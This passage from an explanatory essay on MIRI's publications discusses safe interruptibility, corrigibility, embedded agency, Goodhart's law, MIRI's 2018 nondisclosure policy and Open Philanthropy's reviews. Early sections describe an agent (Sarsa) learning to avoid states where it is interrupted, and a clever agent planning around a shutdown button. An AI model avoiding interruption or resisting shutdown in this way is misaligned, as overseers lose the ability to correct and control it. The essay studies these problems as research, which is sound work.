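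Sarsa is not safely interruptible, because its target includes the action that the interruption forces on the agent. Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. Without interruptions, the best policy moves to the second state and is worth 2, while staying in the first state is worth 1.8. If interruptions in the second state succeed at least half the time, the value of moving there falls below 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, avoiding the state where it is interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa fixes this with a small change to the target, replacing the forced action with one drawn from the agent's usual policy.

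They also prove the weaker property for a modified version of an ideal agent by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. The agent can learn any deterministic computable environment, but no computer can run it. They don't use AIXI because it doesn't explore enough to guarantee that it learns to act optimally.

All of these results require the button to fail some of the time. If it always worked, the agent might never find out what happens in the situations where people interrupt it. Under one schedule that works for Q-learning, the agent ignores an interruption with probability 1/√n in a state it has visited n times. The chance of failure is therefore one in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. Operators may find this hard to accept when they need to interrupt a robot to prevent an accident. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the failure rate can fall faster.

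The UAI paper also solves an easier problem than the one in *Corrigibility*. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right reward function and only want to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. Soares and colleagues assume that the utility function may be wrong and that the agent is clever enough to plan around the shutdown button. MIRI presents interruptibility as an attempt to formalize one part of corrigibility, an agent's indifference to changes in its everyday behaviour, whereas utility indifference concerns changes to its goals.

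### Why one paper reached UAI

The UAI paper's setting was familiar to its reviewers because Q-learning and Sarsa are textbook algorithms. The paper could also use existing theorems about when they converge. Its main results are positive, since one algorithm already has the desired property and the other needs only a small change to get it. *Corrigibility* instead uses its own three-step model and shows that its best proposal fails. A negative result like this may help start a new line of research, but conference reviewers often want a solution.

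The two papers also had different collaborators. Orseau, who wrote "Safely Interruptible Agents" with Armstrong, worked at Google DeepMind and had already published on reinforcement learning. His expertise could have improved the paper, but UAI's reviewing was double blind, so his name and employer should not have influenced the decision unless a reviewer guessed who had written it. Armstrong's involvement can't explain the difference in venue, because he also co-wrote "Corrigibility".

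MIRI's other UAI paper that year, on the grain of truth problem, doesn't separate the two explanations, because it also combined a reinforcement learning setting with a lead author from outside MIRI. Kosoy's paper is more informative. It had a formal reinforcement learning setting and a positive theorem but no outside co-author, and it appeared only at a workshop. That fits the idea that collaborators matter, but Kosoy may never have submitted it to a main conference. Carey's paper had a single author and a largely negative result and still appeared at a conference, though its subject was an easier fit there because the conference was devoted to ethics and society.

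There is no public record of where else these authors submitted their work. If Soares and colleagues never sent *Corrigibility* to a main conference, its absence from one is no evidence of how reviewers there would have judged it. The paper introduced a problem without solving it, and a new workshop on AI and ethics was a natural place for that. The formal setting is the more likely explanation for UAI's decision, since reviewers could see it and were not supposed to know who the authors were. But the authors' expertise probably helped determine that setting, and a handful of papers is too few to tell how much each contributed.

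## Why some major papers stayed on arXiv

A paper may stay on arXiv because its authors never submitted it anywhere else, or because a journal rejected it. For most of MIRI's preprints, nobody has said publicly which happened. The only known rejection is that of the paper on functional decision theory, and it is known only because a referee wrote about it.

MIRI intended to submit "Logical Induction" to a journal. In the comments on Soares's 2016 post *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI told a reader that the paper was "being submitted to journals." MIRI still lists no journal version. A journal may have rejected the paper, or MIRI may have withdrawn it or never submitted it.

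MIRI also seems to have submitted at least one paper to the AI conference IJCAI. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) mentions "the IJCAI reviews" while predicting how readers would respond to "Inductive Coherence". He doesn't name the reviewed paper or say whether IJCAI accepted it.

A journal version can also come late. In 2016 Bensinger described an early draft of Kosoy's work on estimators as useful research that would do little to build relationships with academics, but said MIRI might revise it for publication someday. The work appeared in a journal four years later.

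### Reasons for and against submitting

MIRI's staff saw some value in refereed papers. In the fundraising post, MIRI told donors that its researchers and associates had co-written two papers that year at UAI, which it called a top AI venue. Bensinger said MIRI planned to publish more papers at such venues. He hoped "Logical Induction" would lead to collaborations with academics.

He also gave a reason not to prioritize publication: a non-profit can do research that neither companies nor universities reward, and it would lose this advantage if it pressured its own staff to publish. MIRI was also short of time, and in the same comments a MIRI staff member named technical writing as one of its main bottlenecks.

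Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, complains that AI has no venue for a paper whose main point is that its authors used to be confused about something and are now a little less confused. Such an advance is hard to present as impressive because it tends to sound obvious once stated. He apologizes that the papers he wrote for academic publication poorly explain what had confused him.

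Several refereed versions leave out proofs because of length, but none of these statements gives length as a reason to avoid journals. A journal can print a very long paper, as one did for Kosoy and Appel.

### Two papers without an obvious journal

"Embedded Agency", by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, began as slides and blog posts in 2018. According to MIRI, they posted it on arXiv on 25 February 2019 and revised it twice in 2020. It already served as an introduction to MIRI's work before it was on arXiv. In November 2018, MIRI added a note to its *2018 research plans and predictions* that referred readers to "Embedded Agency" for a full account of four of MIRI's research problems.

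Demski and Garrabrant contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, affects it only through the controls, and can in principle hold a complete model of it in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, which makes four things harder for her:

- **Decision theory.** Alexei can compare what happens when he presses different buttons, but Emmy's choice is itself an event in the world she is reasoning about.
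- **Embedded world-models.** Emmy is smaller than her world and can't store an exact model of it, particularly since the model would have to include her own thoughts.
- **Robust delegation.** She may have to trust a successor more capable than she is.
- **Subsystem alignment.** She is made of parts, and some of them may work against each other. If she searches for a program to solve a problem, for instance, she may find one that pursues a goal of its own.

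Much of the material in Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency" was already in the 2014 agenda and the papers that followed it. The paper contains no major new theorem. Its contribution is to trace problems that had looked separate to a single cause, which is that the agent is part of its environment.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" (2018), by David Manheim and Garrabrant, also grew out of a blog post. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. MIRI quotes Garrabrant's point that the name covers several phenomena, and the paper distinguishes four. Suppose a health service notices that lower blood pressure goes with better health among ordinary patients, and starts to use blood pressure as its measure of success.

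- **Regressional.** The patients with the lowest readings are partly those whose monitors happened to read low. If real differences and measurement errors vary equally, and both follow a bell curve, patients who read 20 points below average are really only about 10 points below it.
- **Extremal.** The pattern holds for ordinary patients but fails at the extremes, where very low blood pressure is a sign of shock.
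- **Causal.** Someone adjusts the monitors to read lower. The measure improves, but nobody's health does, because the reading doesn't cause good health.
- **Adversarial.** Clinics that earn a bonus for low readings start to turn away sick patients.

The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A more accurate monitor helps with the first problem but does nothing about clinics that choose their patients.

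Neither paper is a typical journal article. "Embedded Agency" has little for a referee to check if they are looking for theorems. Statisticians might find the regressional case in the Goodhart paper too elementary because they would recognize it as regression to the mean, and economists might think the same of the adversarial case, which resembles a familiar problem with incentives. Some journals publish surveys, but usually of fields with a large literature, and much of the work on embedded agency came from one institute. These are plausible reasons why the papers have no journal version, but the authors haven't given them, and it isn't known whether they submitted either paper.

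Since 2025, arXiv's computer science section has required survey and position papers to pass peer review before it posts them. These MIRI papers would fall under that rule today if arXiv classed them as either type.

### The decision to keep research private

In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI had recently made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". New results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected safety benefit.

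One of Soares's reasons was that MIRI's ideas might also help people build more powerful AI before anyone could make it safe. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. A programmer can use interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, to find how large a rounding error could be, but it doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. MIRI should spread results like interval arithmetic widely, but publishing results like probability theory might do harm, and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind a given result was.

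Soares reports that this worry had also led him and other researchers to shy away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. Researchers said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to share nothing outside. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impression, which outsiders can't check.

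Soares also said that MIRI was in a hurry and that explaining half-formed ideas took time away from research. He thought outsiders gained little from such ideas, just as most scientists could safely skip Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity and magnetism and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside scientific feedback, and show donors that its work deserved support. It would also be less able to collaborate with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 it had more money and saw less need to win people over.

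The policy didn't cover everything. MIRI's 2018 fundraising post listed recent public work on agent foundations and promised two larger papers. One, "The Inner Alignment Problem", is almost certainly an earlier title for "Risks from Learned Optimization", which has the same five authors and appeared in June 2019. The other was by Soares, who had found a solution to the original tiling agents problem. He wrote that the paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and that he wasn't spending much time on papers. MIRI's list of papers has no such paper through 2020.

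By the counts given earlier, MIRI's agent theory papers had fallen from about twelve a year to two by 2018 and stayed low afterwards, so most of the drop came before the announcement. In 2017 MIRI had started a research programme that involved building software to test its ideas, and this may have taken time away from papers. The counts don't show how much of the later work was finished but withheld.

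### Open Philanthropy's reviews

The reviews of the HOL paper were part of a wider attempt by Open Philanthropy in 2016 to judge MIRI's research directly. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI chose four papers and the result on logical induction, which was not yet written up. The HOL paper, which is about reflection, was one of the four and had already passed review at the ITP conference.

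Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were outside reviewers. Four technical advisers to Open Philanthropy also took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

Much like referees, the outside reviewers judged whether the work was new, technically sound, significant and clear. They also had to estimate how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results. The advisers considered whether the work addressed a real obstacle to safe AI and how promising it was compared with other safety research.

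Before the reviews began, Soares estimated the probability that outside reviewers would call each paper "good" rather than "bad" or "meh". The table lists his estimates.

| Work | Outside reviews | Soares's forecast of "good" | Effort to produce similar results | Promise, according to advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 1 | 10% | Well under a year for one of the few qualified people | "Fairly typical"; "less promising than usual" |
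| Inductive Coherence | 2 | 20% | No estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | 2 | 8% | A couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write up; a day or two for a graduate student | One of the same two ratings |
| Optimal Predictors (draft) | 2 | 25% | Not public | Not public |
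| Logical induction (unwritten) | 0 | None | Not public | Not public |

The HOL paper did much better than Soares had expected. Its outside reviewer called it an important milestone, while the draft on optimal predictors got very mixed reviews. Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction from a presentation, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the work confidential.

Open Philanthropy published the reviews of the three finished papers. One reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" saw no reason to prefer the paper's standard of good reasoning, and objected that its algorithm takes doubly exponential time. Soares replied that earlier ideal methods could not run on any computer, so a very slow algorithm was progress. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could determine in general how close the algorithm's current estimate was to its final one. Garrabrant and colleagues soon proved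 a similar limit for logical inductors.

The most serious technical criticism concerned "Asymptotic Convergence". One reviewer found gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on. The proof selects a series of predictions of random length, and the reviewer pointed out that knowing part of the series could reveal information about later results. The proof also applies a bound for fixed numbers to a random quantity. The reviewer thought the argument could probably be repaired with considerable effort.

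Soares had written beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect. He now conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor wrote a clarification, which the group added to the arXiv version. Soares says it settled the first problem but doesn't mention the second, and there is no sign that the reviewer checked the clarification.

Soares defended the paper on another point, the reviewer's question of why it didn't use a standard method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. He answered that this method fails on the paper's coin-toss example, where it ends up favoring whichever forecaster was lucky.

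Open Philanthropy found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from the HOL paper. It compared the combined output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that the agenda would do little to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000 for one year instead. Its reasons for giving anything included doubt about its own assessment and MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem.

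MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable. But it had more confidence than the reviewers did in the two papers they liked least, because those papers had led directly to logical induction. MIRI said that its explanations might have been weak, or that the papers alone might not have been enough to show why the results mattered.

The reviewers had no power to accept a paper or demand changes before it appeared. One noted that, as a journal referee, they would have asked for a comparison with E. Mark Gold's work on how a learner can identify a language from examples. A journal could have required that comparison and sent the repaired proof back to the person who found the gaps. But journals rarely publish referee reports, and few referees have to consider whether a theorem will make AI safer.

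The reviews were also uneven. One reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" said that an existing theorem covered some cases of unlimited delay, while the other knew of no earlier work on such delays. A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" left the questions on technical quality blank but wrote elsewhere that the theorems seemed correct.

### Is acceptance good evidence?

A commenter whom Bensinger addresses as Gregory argued in 2016 that MIRI's thin publication record should worry donors. He accepted that MIRI might not be aiming for academic publication, but he saw few other signs of good research, such as endorsements and collaborations, and said the experts who had examined the work directly were unimpressed. He doubted that specialists needed long conversations with MIRI to see the value of its papers. Most donors can't check a proof in logic, and he didn't think MIRI's assurances could justify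 a budget of about $2 million a year.

MIRI's staff replied that reviewers tend to reward difficulty, which has little to do with usefulness. Bensinger agreed that the two weakest papers were technically unimpressive, and said that the proof in one had taken less than a week. He thought the achievement was knowing what to look for. Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had written that he expected the ideas that finally make AI safe to be so simple that a referee would wonder why nobody had thought of them sooner. He took a hard-looking MIRI proof as a sign that the researchers were still struggling to understand the subject.

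Bensinger also disputed the sample, pointing out that Open Philanthropy had left out the only paper MIRI sent that was aimed at academic publication, the UAI paper on the grain of truth problem. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review. Open Philanthropy's stated criteria may explain the omission, because it wanted to avoid older work that might involve Christiano, its adviser, and the paper builds on his work on reflective oracles.

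Gregory bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable. He lost, and the money went to MIRI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years, while recalling that it had found the technical quality of the research hard to judge. The larger grant shows that a funder's view can change within a year, but it doesn't show whether the theorems are important.

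Both sides have a point, because reviewers are better at finding errors than at judging importance. The reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" found gaps that its authors had been confident weren't there, and arXiv's moderators don't attempt that kind of check. This supports Gregory's case for outside checking, though acceptance doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct. The UAI paper on the grain of truth contained a claim that two of its authors later corrected. On importance, reviewers saw little value in two papers that soon led to MIRI's best-known result, and "Corrigibility" is still influential although it appeared only at a workshop. But MIRI can't use its successes to vouch for everything else it left unreviewed, and after 2018 outsiders couldn't examine much of its research.

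### MIRI's work now

MIRI no longer focuses on this kind of research. According to its *Research* page, MIRI announced in 2024 that alignment research had moved too slowly, both at MIRI and elsewhere, and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. It now tries to persuade policymakers to halt the development of increasingly general AI. Its technical governance researchers study the practical questions a halt raises, and have proposed an international agreement to stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications.

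Alignment is now a fairly small part of MIRI's work. MIRI's page presents three older alignment papers: "Corrigibility", "Logical Induction" and Critch's paper on Löb's theorem. Only Critch's paper appeared in a journal, and MIRI still presents it under its preprint title.
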